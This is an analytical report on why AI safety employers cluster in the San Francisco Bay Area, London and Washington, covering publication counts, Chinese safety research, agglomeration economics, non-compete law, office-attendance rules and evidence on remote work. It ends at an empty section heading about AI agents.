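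The labs also contribute to more papers than they lead. Google DeepMind staff helped write 107 of the safety papers, but DeepMind led only 42. MATS, the fellowship programme, led 48, the most of any organisation on the list. Lab researchers often advise or join projects that others run, so papers they work on can count for a university somewhere else.

Companies published 37% of papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, compared with 29% of papers on generative AI as a whole. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes 255 of the safety papers to companies and 438 to universities, after dividing each paper among its authors' institutions.

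Conference papers make dedicated safety organisations look smaller than they are, because they leave out much of the field's work, which often appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports or blog posts. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are about interpretability, 26 are about policy and governance, and nine are about AI control. Yet at least one organisation, the UK AI Security Institute, was hiring for a team with "control" in its name in February 2026.

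### Safety research in China

The main regular count of Chinese work comes from Concordia AI, an organisation that advises on safe AI development with a focus on China. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and named 11 key research groups. The 2026 edition, announced in July in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and finds that Shanghai AI Lab contributed to roughly one paper in ten, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Single months can be unusual, but nearly fourfold growth in about two years is hard to explain by chance.

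Much Chinese AI safety research resembles work done in London or Berkeley. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a test of how well AI models can break into computer systems, which Shanghai AI Lab built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The newsletter also covers a security evaluation of 15 coding models by a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The think tank observes that Chinese evaluations more often check whether a model complies with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus on frontier risks and malicious intent. Western researchers counting safety papers could reasonably exclude work on domestic compliance, which would make China's safety field look smaller.

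Few of these researchers hold AI safety jobs in the strict sense. Most of the key groups are at universities, where professors may split their time between safety and other topics. Nick Corvino, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that scarce philanthropy and a lack of established full-time posts limit careers in independent safety research, which he says has "basically no money". EconoTimes notes that nobody has published figures on how much independent groups receive. Chinese law also restricts foreign funding. A foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account. These rules make it much harder for an American funder to pay for a new nonprofit in Beijing than for one in Berkeley.

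Chinese companies have begun to create dedicated AI safety jobs. In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, formed an Alignment & Preparedness team within its AI research unit, Seed, and began recruiting ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report that no other frontier lab in China had such a department. The team will have hubs in China and the United States, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026), so some of the new jobs may be in America. On the government side, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the new China AI Safety and Development Association pivotal for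 how China governs frontier AI.

Western job lists include almost none of China's AI safety jobs. The only entry with an Asian tag on the 80,000 Hours list is Concordia AI, which had one open role and no "AI safety & policy" tag. Chinese doctoral students presumably find work through other channels, but so few of these jobs are visible from outside China that any worldwide estimate of job concentration leaves out most jobs in the second-largest producer of safety research.

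### How much more concentrated jobs are than papers

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended employers with a tag for the country | 64% | 23% | 0% |
| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 21% | 4% | 12% |
| Most-cited AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 30% | 6% | 16% |

The gap between shares of jobs and shares of articles is too large for data problems to explain, although the rows use different units and definitions of AI safety, so dividing one by another would be falsely precise. San Francisco alone had 54% of the roles in the older job-board count, while the whole United States has 40% of safety articles even in the edition that gives it the largest share. The difference is proportionally greatest for Britain. The UK AI Security Institute alone posted 6% of the vacancies on the job board over three years, a larger share than all of Britain has of the articles.

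Much of the difference comes from who counts as having an AI safety job. Academics and students write most of the papers, and they work wherever their universities are. A lecturer in Munich who publishes two safety papers a year adds to Germany's total but may never have held, or applied for, a job that is mainly about AI safety. If every such lecturer were counted in proportion to the time they spend on safety, the jobs would look more dispersed, perhaps much more.

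Many jobs in the hubs produce no papers, and only 43% of postings on the job board asked for research skills. Because of this and the labs' secrecy, publication data understates the importance of San Francisco, London and Washington as places to work.

The job lists overstate San Francisco's share of AI safety jobs because English-speaking nonprofits compile them and include few Chinese employers. Adding China would lower that share, but probably not by much for now, because most Chinese safety research is part of ordinary university work and ByteDance's new team is looking for only ten people. The Bay Area likely has between a third and a half of the jobs whose main task is AI safety.

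## Why do AI safety employers cluster?

AI safety employers cluster mainly because the staff, money, frontier labs and governments they depend on are already in a few cities. Researchers may also do better work near one another, but the best-known evidence for this recently became much weaker. Employers must think the advantages are large, because the hubs are expensive. CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent* (2026) estimates that a typical tech company with 500 staff pays $91 million a year for labour and office space in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with $36 million in Quebec City, the cheapest market it covers.

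### Sharing, matching and learning

Economists call the gains from firms and workers being near each other agglomeration. *Micro-Foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* (Duranton and Puga, 2003) sorts the explanations for these gains into three mechanisms: sharing, matching and learning.

*Sharing* means several organisations split the cost of something that none of them could afford, or fully use, alone. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, gives new AI safety organisations office space, operational support and access to a network of experts. A three-person start-up could hardly pay for its own seminar rooms and events staff. According to Constellation's job advertisement *Program Coordinator (UX)*, more than 200 people from dozens of organisations use the building each week.

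*Matching* means that workers and employers are more likely to suit each other in a large market. Suppose a nonprofit needs a combination of skills that one researcher in 50 has. If 20 researchers live nearby, the chance that at least one qualifies is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. With 200 researchers, it is 98%. A large market also makes it safer to accept a job that depends on a two-year grant, since another employer may be hiring when the money runs out. Constellation does some of this matching itself. One of its four stated strategies is placing people in jobs across the field, and according to its advertisement, dozens of past participants went on to safety roles at employers such as METR, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes. Some of them would presumably have found such jobs anyway.

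*Learning* means that people pick up ideas and skills from their neighbours, including things nobody has written down. In a testimonial that Constellation chose for its website, the director of Epoch AI says that every lunch there "sparks rich discussions about AI's future". Ruby's wiki page *The SF Bay Area*, last updated in 2020, quotes a less promotional remark from someone who thought that discussions in person were far ahead of what people were publishing on blogs. If so, a reader in another country was missing part of the field's knowledge.

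Learning would be the strongest research justification for hubs, but it is also the hardest mechanism to study. In *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, Puga (2009) wrote that economists had good models of sharing and matching but did not understand learning in cities deeply enough.

### Do researchers produce more in larger clusters?

The best-known estimate comes from Moretti (2021), *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, which followed 109,846 inventors through American patent records. A cluster in this study is one research field in one city, such as computer science in Seattle, and its size is the number of inventors there who file patents. The ten largest computer science clusters had 69% of the country's inventors in that field, and the ten largest semiconductor clusters had 77% of the inventors in theirs.

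Moretti compared each inventor's output across years when the surrounding cluster differed in size, either because the inventor had moved or because the cluster had grown or shrunk. He controlled for lasting differences between inventors, firms, cities and fields. A cluster 1% larger was associated with about 0.07% more patents per inventor (an elasticity of 0.0676). This would predict about 5% more patents per inventor in a cluster twice as large, and 17% more in one ten times as large.

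A correlation like this could arise even if clusters did nothing for inventors. Promising inventors might move to large clusters just as their careers take off, or a local subsidy might both attract inventors and pay for more patents. Moretti tested the first possibility by tracking inventors' output in the years before and after a move. To test the second, he predicted each cluster's growth from changes in the number of inventors in other cities, which a local subsidy should not affect.

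Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*, found a serious mistake in each test. The test based on moves did not use the change in cluster size that moving produces, and the effect disappeared when Wiebe corrected this. In the other test, Moretti's code calculated changes from one city to the next instead of changes within the same city over time. When Wiebe fixed the code, the estimate was no longer statistically significant. The American Economic Review (2026), which had published Moretti's paper, printed the comment in July.

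Wiebe leaves open the possibility that cluster size has an effect. Patent records sometimes show a move that never happened, and such errors would push the result towards zero. Wiebe's appendix also still finds the original correlation, with an elasticity of 0.0588 in a dataset that other people can reproduce. That implies about 15% more patents in a cluster ten times larger. Moretti had also reported that larger clusters produce better patents, but the corrected result has the opposite sign. With the fullest set of controls, a cluster ten times larger is associated with about 16% fewer citations per patent. This may be because companies in large clusters file weak patents to use in lawsuits.

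The funder Coefficient Giving hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's work, the main evidence on tech clusters behind its housing grants. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, a plain-language account of the errors, Wiebe advises readers not to "update too much on this paper".

Better evidence for learning comes from *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026), which estimates how local inventors are affected when a top inventor, one of the most productive 5%, moves to their area. Top inventors may choose places that are already thriving, so the study used differences in state income tax to predict who would move where. A tax rise in New Jersey, for example, might send an inventor to California for reasons unrelated to the quality of research there. One extra arrival raised local patenting by 6% overall, and by 4% among inventors who had never shared a patent or an employer with the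 newcomer. Collaboration and company training cannot easily explain that 4%, so it is probably the closest thing to a direct measurement of ideas spreading through a place.

The 6% figure is an average over 716 areas, and the average area received a top inventor less than once every two years. The figure is a poor guide to the effect of one more researcher in the Bay Area, where two commuting zones received 14% of the 9,178 moves in the data.

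Neither study covers AI safety, and both use patents filed before 2010. Safety researchers mostly produce papers, software, evaluations and advice. They can post results online the day they finish them, so distance should matter less to them than it did to an inventor in 1985. But a young field with few textbooks may depend more on conversation. Patent data cannot show which effect is larger, or whether extra research makes AI safer.

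Even the 17 per cent gain in output that Moretti originally estimated could not by itself justify paying two and a half times as much in the Bay Area as in Quebec City. The comparison is rough, because some of the extra pay in California goes to more skilled people, but being able to hire them is a separate advantage from making them more productive once they arrive.

### Frontier labs and venture capital

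A lab's safety staff generally work near the people who train its models. This probably improves their research, since a new safety method may require changes to how a model is trained. It also means that when OpenAI and Anthropic chose to base themselves in San Francisco, they largely determined where their safety jobs would be.

Independent organisations have less to gain from being near the labs. They can use publicly available models from anywhere, and access to unreleased models depends more on permission than on distance. Living nearby does make it easier to learn what the labs are working on and to recruit people who leave them. The UK AI Security Institute opened an office in San Francisco although its home city already had Google DeepMind. The institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives three reasons: to hire more people, to work closely with its American counterpart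 and to engage with the wider AI research community.

Venture capital helps explain why so many AI companies are in the Bay Area. According to CBRE, which cites the investment database Pitchbook, the region has attracted 80% of American venture funding for AI since 2020, though it has only about a sixth of the country's AI-skilled workers. The region also has most of the country's largest AI start-ups and two of its five top-ranked university AI programmes.

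The 80% is a share of dollars, and a few very large investments in companies that were already in San Francisco could account for much of it. An ordinary founder in Chicago may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than one would guess from the figure. Investors attract founders to a region, but they also go where companies already are.

Most of this money reaches AI safety indirectly, through the labs' safety teams and a few start-ups that sell safety tools. Nonprofits have no shares to sell, so they need donors, and those donors influenced where the first safety organisations settled.

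### How the first hubs began

In February 2005 the Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI, moved to Silicon Valley. In its announcement, quoted on Ruby's wiki page, the institute said the move would allow "better contact with donors" and help it find staff and collaborators. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is in Berkeley. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving grew, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in 2013.

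Oxford's start owed more to chance. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the university. That year James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the institute, according to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's researchers, calls it surprising that the institute ever started, because academic funders prefer subjects with an established reputation. The institute had an initial term of three years, and early on it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

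The institute's first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement, not AI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Oxford became a centre of AI safety because Bostrom already worked there when the subject of his book changed to AI.

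The Oxford case also shows that a donor need not live near a grantee. Sandberg describes Martin promoting the institute during visits to Oxford. But local support mattered more in the end. According to The Decoder, the university faculty blocked the institute's fundraising and hiring, and it closed in April 2024. By then the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun as part of the institute, was independent.

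London's rise began with DeepMind, which was founded there in 2010. One of the founders, Demis Hassabis, spoke at the Oxford institute's first AI conference the following January, so the two communities were in contact early. Google bought the company in 2014, but Hassabis kept it in London. In Fortune (2026), he says that the talent was already there and that he expected to have "the field to ourselves" for four or five years. Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder* reports that another founder, Mustafa Suleyman, also thought that distance from Silicon Valley had helped. These accounts may be biased, because successful founders tend to remember their decisions as wise, and founders of failed London start-ups are rarely asked about their choice of city. Still, if the accounts are right, DeepMind succeeded partly because it stayed outside the main cluster.

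### Why early locations persist

An early choice of city can last long after the reasons for it have gone. Suppose 100 researchers live in City A, where housing costs each of them $20,000 a year more than in City B, and each values every colleague in the same city at $1,000 a year. Anyone who moves to B alone saves $20,000 but loses 99 colleagues, worth $99,000. If all 100 moved together, each would save $20,000 and lose nothing. A smaller group would gain only if it had more than 80 members. A hub's survival is therefore weak evidence that it is in the best place, because researchers may stay only because nobody gains by leaving alone.

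In game theory, a choice that people converge on because they expect others to make it is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A commenter on *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that the American East Coast could achieve Berkeley's "Schelling status". Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart for people to meet every week, whereas the Bay Area's effective altruists mostly live in Berkeley itself. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people in AI safety belong to it.)

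Small organisations sometimes move. 80,000 Hours announced in May 2016 that it was moving to the Bay Area, had visas for its whole team by April 2017, and went back to Britain in 2019. But both places had a large community of potential colleagues. Moving to a city without one would have been a much bigger sacrifice.

### Non-compete clauses

The Bay Area may also be strong because California does not enforce non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from joining a rival for a fixed period. British courts do enforce them if they are a reasonable way to protect an employer's business, according to TechSpot. Former DeepMind employees said the clauses lasted six months for many researchers on important projects such as Google's Gemini models, and up to a year for senior staff. Some spend this time on "garden leave", with full pay but no work. Google defended the clauses as standard,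 according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

California's ban on non-compete agreements should strengthen both matching and learning. If people can change jobs within weeks, they move to the employers that value them most and bring their knowledge with them. Start-ups benefit especially, because they need experienced staff and don't yet have any to lose.

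However, the reports about DeepMind are only weak evidence on job mobility, because they show that the clauses delay some people but not how many would otherwise have moved. London also became a major hub without a ban on non-competes, so a ban cannot be essential. A clause against joining competitors may not cover a researcher who leaves DeepMind for a government institute or a nonprofit that builds no rival model. The ban probably matters a good deal for moves between frontier labs and much less for where safety nonprofits locate.

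### Why policy jobs are in capitals

Policy work is in Washington, London and Brussels because the officials and legislators are there. Government jobs are usually where the departments are, and outside advisers need to meet the people they advise, often at short notice while a bill or regulation can still change. Employers based elsewhere therefore advertise posts in these capitals, as Apollo Research and Anthropic did for national security work.

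Being near other AI safety organisations is a secondary reason for policy employers to locate in Washington. A policy adviser would have good reason to work there even if no other AI safety organisation did, whereas a technical researcher who moved there without colleagues would lose most of the benefits of a hub. Once several policy organisations have arrived, they can also hire from one another and from government.

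London is the hardest case to interpret because it is both a capital and the home of DeepMind. The British government could put its institute near both ministers and a frontier lab. The American government can't do this because Washington and San Francisco are on opposite coasts. American policy and technical jobs therefore form two clusters, while in Britain they largely share one.

### Better research or easier hiring?

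Some of these causes make researchers more productive, while others only make them easier to hire or fund. The difference would show if a ten-person nonprofit moved from Berkeley to Denver with all its staff and grants. Its research would suffer immediately from the loss of shared facilities and conversations with other groups. It might later struggle to replace people who left or to meet potential donors. Non-compete law and Berkeley's status as the expected meeting place would also matter mostly when it next recruited.

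Better matching can help a nonprofit hire a more suitable engineer, which improves its work, or hire an equally good one two months sooner, which mainly saves time. A lab's safety team is more productive when it works near colleagues who train models, and a policy adviser who leaves the capital probably becomes less effective.

This distinction affects how much the field would lose if its jobs were more spread out. When people learn from their neighbours, total output rises. But if a donor funds a Berkeley group over an equally good one in Toronto because the Berkeley group was easier to meet, the choice benefits Berkeley but not the field as a whole. Donors could remove much of Berkeley's advantage by looking for applicants elsewhere. It would be harder to recreate daily conversation among hundreds of researchers, though how well remote teams can work without it is a separate question.

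The evidence that hubs help with hiring and funding is more direct, because employers name these as reasons for moving. The Singularity Institute mentioned donors and staff, and the UK AI Security Institute mentioned hiring. There is much less evidence from within the field that hubs improve people's work. A 2017 survey by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, found that moving to the Bay Area because of the organisation's programmes was one of the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had increased. But the people willing to move were probably the most committed already, and the organisation was assessing its own programmes. Access to staff and money seems to explain more of the clustering than higher productivity does.

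### The costs of clustering

CBRE's figures work out to an annual cost of about $182,000 per employee in the Bay Area and $72,000 in Quebec City. If safety nonprofits faced the same costs, a grant that paid for ten people in Berkeley would pay for 25 in Quebec City. A Bay Area nonprofit can try to save money by paying less than nearby companies, but then its staff must cover the area's living costs on lower salaries.

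Competition for staff is another disadvantage of clustering. In August, Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the data company Zeki Data in which OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining ground in the market for AI talent while DeepMind was losing it. Current and former DeepMind staff blamed generous cash offers from rivals and the lab's shift from open-ended science towards commercial products, among other things. DeepMind is in London, so distance from San Francisco doesn't prevent poaching, but a hub probably makes it easier because employees can accept a rival's offer without moving house.

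Whether poaching harms AI safety depends on where people go. If an evaluator leaves one safety nonprofit for another, the field keeps their skills and may use them better, though the first employer loses what it spent on training them. If the same person leaves to make a lab's models more capable, AI safety loses a worker. Nonprofits are especially vulnerable to poaching in cities where they compete with salaries funded by venture capital.

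Ideas also spread to people their originators would rather not help. Safety researchers usually want other labs to copy a good safeguard, but the same conversations and job changes also spread methods for making models more powerful, which could intensify the race between companies that worries many safety researchers. Nearby researchers may also copy one another's choice of problems. The post *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists groupthink among the dangers of concentration, but also accepts that the benefits of clustering could be large enough to make new hubs a mistake.

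Finally, crowding in a hub can limit access to people as well as raise rents. Ruby's page quotes a 2017 complaint that newcomers to the Bay Area arrived expecting a community and found "a tiny number of well-connected people" whose time everyone wanted. Each new arrival adds to the demand for those people's limited time. A larger hub may therefore offer more jobs and colleagues but give each newcomer less contact with the people they most hoped to learn from.

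## Can AI safety work be done remotely?

A researcher with a laptop and rented computing power can do a good deal of AI safety work from anywhere, and a few safety organisations don't require staff to work in an office. But the largest employers want staff in an office for between 25% and 60% of their time. Studies of remote work support them on two points: people who work apart seem to come up with fewer new ideas together, and newcomers get less feedback.

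### Office rules at the largest employers

Anthropic expects all staff to be in one of its offices at least 25% of the time. According to its November 2026 careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, most staff are in the Bay Area, and some who live further away come in for one week a month. An engineer in Denver could keep that up for years, but one in Nairobi would have to fly to the Bay Area twelve times a year and would need permission to work in the United States.

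Some of Anthropic's safety teams are stricter. For *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, advertised in early 2026, the company preferred candidates based in the Bay Area. For *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, advertised that winter, it would consider remote work only for exceptional candidates, case by case. Job labels can also mislead applicants. *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) is labeled "Remote-Friendly (Travel-Required)", but the listing's data also class the job as "On-Site", and the 25% rule applies.

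In an older exchange, preserved in *All of Ben Podgursky's Comments + Replies*, Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote that the company's office rule "certainly loses us some talent" but seemed worth it for the cultural benefits. Jones had noticed that time zone differences caused most of the friction with remote staff, and suggested that Anthropic might require a similar time zone instead of office attendance, but the company kept the rule.

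OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role, which was open in September 2026, is based in San Francisco. The company asks for three days a week in the office and offers help with relocation.

Google DeepMind gives its safety team more choice of city. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) are open to other locations but expect most staff to do their best work in San Francisco or London. The American version of the advertisement, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), lets applicants choose between San Francisco, Mountain View and New York. Google DeepMind's *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity* lists ten company locations, including Bangalore, Tokyo and Zurich. But when the safety team recruited in 2025, Google DeepMind said the Zurich option on the job listing was for a different team.

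This is still looser than DeepMind's earlier policy. A reader of an older recruitment post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment*, asked about remote work and was told "Unfortunately not". Another reader guessed that 90% of interested people outside London would not move there even with a free visa. If the true figure was even half that, DeepMind was choosing from a much smaller pool than it could have had.

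The UK AI Security Institute has the strictest conditions. Applicants for its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* post, which closed in September 2026, had to be based in the UK and willing to work in the London office at least three days a week. They also needed two levels of security clearance. The first normally requires five years' residence in the UK and the second around ten. Another post, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, has the same office rule, but eligibility for clearance, which typically requires two years' residence, is preferred rather than required. The biology post's list of benefits includes government offices in six other British cities "where applicable", so the London rule may have exceptions.

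### Remote jobs and their conditions

In the 80,000 Hours list of recommended employers, 36% of the AI safety entries have a "Remote, Global" tag, but those entries had only 52 of the 274 open roles, or 19%. Four of the tagged entries (Apart Research, Epoch AI, the Institute for Law & AI and the Safe AI Forum) have no other region tag, and they had 15 roles between them. The 19% is rough because some of the 52 roles were probably in offices (FAR AI, which had 17 of them, also hires in Berkeley), and because the list gives no number for eight of the remote-tagged entries, including METR. None of the three frontier labs has the tag.

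Even fully remote employers usually restrict where their staff can live. Epoch AI is fully remote and can hire in many countries from Pacific Time to Central European Time, according to its *Researcher / Senior Researcher*. People elsewhere may apply, but they may have to attend meetings during working hours in those time zones, according to its *Expression of Interest*. In winter, a 9 a.m. meeting in California is at 6 p.m. in Berlin, 10:30 p.m. in Bangalore and 1 a.m. in Singapore. Lagos and São Paulo are within the range, so this condition excludes much of Asia but little of Africa or Latin America.

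Apart Research, an AI safety lab with staff in many countries, has similar limits. It wanted a *Research Project Manager* whose working hours overlapped substantially with both US Mountain Time and central Europe. Its *Technical Project Manager* job is "fully remote", with a strong preference for people in Europe, where the team builds tests of harmful manipulation for the EU AI Office. The Safe AI Forum, which organises international meetings on AI risk, advertised a remote events job for 2026 with a strong preference for candidates in the UK, on the US East Coast or in the Bay Area. Remote work of this kind does little for someone in Jakarta.

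Payroll also limits remote hiring. An employer generally has to follow the tax and employment law of each country where its staff live, so a small nonprofit may be unable to hire in a country where it has no legal entity or intermediary. In an older recruitment post, Epoch AI invited applicants to check whether it could hire in their country. Hiring people as contractors avoids some of these problems. FAR.AI's *Technical Ops Specialist (Tools & Systems)* was a three-month contract, open to remote workers who could work American hours. But contractors usually have less security than employees, and a remote job may not help someone emigrate. FAR.AI offered its *Head of Events (Safe AI Forum)* job (2024) either remotely or in Berkeley, but sponsored visas only for people who chose Berkeley.

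Pay often depends on location too. Apart offered its research project manager $30–40 an hour, adjusted for the local cost of living, and the Safe AI Forum also adjusts salaries by location. This lets a nonprofit employ more people on the same grant, but workers who move to a cheaper country save less than they would if their pay stayed the same.

A few employers set hardly any conditions on remote work. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, advertised for someone to investigate AI companies' safety practices. Its job listing, *AI Safety Investigator*, gives the location as "Anywhere in the World".

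Remote organisations also pay for their staff to meet. Epoch AI holds three retreats a year and offers staff the use of an office in Berkeley. Its director praised the lunches at Constellation and evidently values a hub, but doesn't require everyone to live in one. The Safe AI Forum expected its events associate to travel four to eight times a year.

### Remote listings fell as AI hiring grew

Remote work has become much rarer across Bay Area tech. The 2022 and 2026 figures below are from CBRE, and CoStar News' *AI surge buoys offices — for now — in San Francisco, New York* (2025) reports CBRE's figures for the year between.

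| Share of Bay Area tech listings | Mid-2022 | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI roles | 20% | 42% | 57% (June) |
| Remote work mentioned as an option | 24% | 10% | 7% (April) |

In the United States, 18% of tech listings still offered remote work in 2026. The number of tech listings in the Bay Area also roughly halved after mid-2022, so the number of remote ones must have fallen by more than four-fifths.

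CBRE links the decline to AI companies, which it says largely require full-time work in the office. But the growth of AI hiring accounts for at most about two-thirds of the fall, so employers of other tech staff must also have become stricter. If AI employers never offered remote work, all the remote listings in 2022 were for other roles. Those roles made up 80% of listings that year, so 30% of them would have been remote. By 2026 they made up only 43% of listings, but if 30% of them had still been remote, the overall share would have been 13%, not 7%.

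If CBRE is right about AI companies in general, safety staff at the frontier labs have more freedom to work remotely than most people in the industry. Anthropic, for example, requires at least one week a month in the office, far less than five days a week.

### What the studies of remote work measured

None of the four best studies is about AI safety, and only one tests a hybrid schedule, in which people split the week between home and office. The other three compare people who are together with people who are apart.

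*Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century to measure how "disruptive" each was. A paper scores as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the earlier work it drew on, which suggests that it replaced that work. Teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one city, and this held across fields, periods and team sizes. Team members in different cities tended to collaborate on late, technical stages of a project and less often on conceiving the idea or designing the research.

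This is a correlation, and projects that recruit a distant co-author may differ from the start. For example, a team doing a conventional study might add someone in another country who knows a statistical method it needs. The measure also doesn't show whether people work from an office or from home. A DeepMind project split between London and California would count as remote collaboration even if everyone went to an office every day, while two people working from home in the same city would not. The study is therefore better evidence for having a team in one place than for any rule about office days.

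*Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (Brucks and Levav, 2022) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, because participants were randomly assigned to meet in person or by video. In the laboratory, 602 people worked in pairs for five minutes to think of creative uses for an everyday product. Pairs in the same room produced 16.8 ideas on average, 7.9 of which judges rated as creative, compared with 14.7 and 6.7 for pairs on video. Video also reduced the number of ideas in a field experiment with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company in five countries. People on video looked at their partner more and at the room less, which may have narrowed their thinking. They were no worse at choosing the best idea from their list.

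A 15 per cent drop in creative ideas matters, but the experiments tested single short meetings, while a research agenda develops over months. A team can brainstorm at a retreat and do the rest by video, so the result supports Epoch's three retreats a year more than it supports working in an office three days a week.

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) bears most directly on mentoring. It studied software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Before the pandemic, engineers who were in the same building as their whole team received 22% more online comments on their code than engineers with teammates in the other building. This advantage largely disappeared once the pandemic closed the offices and everyone was remote, so sitting together probably caused it.

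Engineers who sat near their teammates also wrote less code, and the reduction was largest for senior engineers, who gave much of the feedback. People who sat near colleagues got smaller pay rises at first and larger ones later. Having even one teammate in the other building reduced the feedback that the rest of the team gave one another. An employer that lets one researcher work remotely may therefore reduce feedback among everyone else in the team.

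The best evidence on hybrid work is a randomised trial at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, published as *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024). The trial covered 1,612 graduate employees in fields such as engineering, marketing and finance. Half of them, chosen by whether their birthday fell on an odd or even date, could work from home two days a week for six months, while the others came in every day. In the hybrid group 4.8% quit, compared with 7.2% of the others. The two groups did not differ in performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, or in how much code their engineers wrote.

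The advertised posts at OpenAI and the UK institute also require three office days a week, so the trial suggests that their staff lose little or nothing compared with working in the office full time. Its results don't apply to people who never come in. It also didn't measure research, where one unusual idea may matter more than a year of good performance reviews.

### Senior researchers and newcomers

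An experienced researcher who already has collaborators and a clear project probably loses least by working remotely, and may get more done. However, the study of software engineers shows that when senior people are no longer in an office helping others, their own output rises while junior colleagues learn more slowly. This can mislead an employer who judges remote work by each person's output, because the gain appears immediately and the loss only years later.

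A fully remote job is riskier for someone new to the field, who needs frequent criticism and has to learn which problems are worth working on, much of which nobody has written down. A hybrid job should preserve most of this, provided mentors come in on the same days. If junior staff had to come in while their supervisors worked from home, they would pay to live in a hub without getting the main benefit.

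Mentoring across organisations can produce research. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that around ten members of its safety team did substantial mentoring of outsiders, and that in a year they had supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Some of those researchers may have been in the same city as their mentors, which weakens this as evidence for remote mentoring.

### Which safety tasks need people in the same place

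Interpretability research on open-weight models is among the easiest technical work to do remotely, because anyone can download such a model, run it on rented chips and publish what they find. Outsiders may even be faster, since DeepMind's safety team admitted that research on models small enough for a single chip goes more quickly on outside infrastructure than on Google's, which suits very large computations. Studying the most capable unreleased models usually requires a job at a lab, but even then the work happens on a remote cluster. Anthropic's decision to base its interpretability team in San Francisco therefore reflects a view about collaboration or security more than a need to be near the machines.

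Whether an evaluation can be done remotely depends on what the evaluator has access to. Testing a public model takes only an internet connection. Apart is recruiting a remote team to evaluate harmful manipulation for the EU AI Office, under a 36-month contract won by a consortium it belongs to. Evaluators of unreleased models may also be able to work from home if the developer trusts their security, since they can query a model without holding a copy of it. Of the tasks discussed here, secret evaluations have the strongest case for working in person. Work on biological or chemical weapons is harder to do remotely because some of the information may be classified and the results could help an attacker. The UK institute's researchers get access to models before release and work with the security services, so it makes sense that the institute requires clearance and UK residence.

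Research that changes how a lab trains or monitors its own models also has to happen inside the lab. OpenAI's agent safety team turns real failures into training data and works closely with the people who train the models. DeepMind's safety team concentrates on projects that its products will use, or that need the weights of the best models, a lot of computing power or confidential knowledge. None of this work strictly requires an office, but all of it depends on many people agreeing to change a system already in use. Someone who only occasionally visits the office could run the experiments but would probably find it harder to get the results adopted. One week a month in the office looks like a reasonable compromise for experienced staff.

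Distance seems to harm theoretical work most when a researcher is choosing a new question and working out how to approach it. Because the work needs almost no equipment, a theorist who is partway through a proof can work anywhere, but one who is looking for a research programme would do better to spend a few months near people with strong opinions about what to work on. Long visits would serve this purpose as well as a permanent move.

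Policy researchers can analyse bills, compare regulations, forecast AI progress and publish reports from home, and Epoch does much of its work this way. Advisers and lobbyists need to be close to officials, so they can't live far from the capital. Organisers of international meetings have to travel wherever they live, and access to a good airport may matter more to them than an office.

By this account, a minority of safety tasks must be done in person, chiefly those involving secrets or officials. For most of the others, being there in person is useful at the start of a project or a career. Many office rules require more than this, but they are simple. If an employer let each researcher negotiate, it could easily end up with teams where half the members are away and nobody is there to answer a newcomer's question.

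### Do AI agents change the answer?

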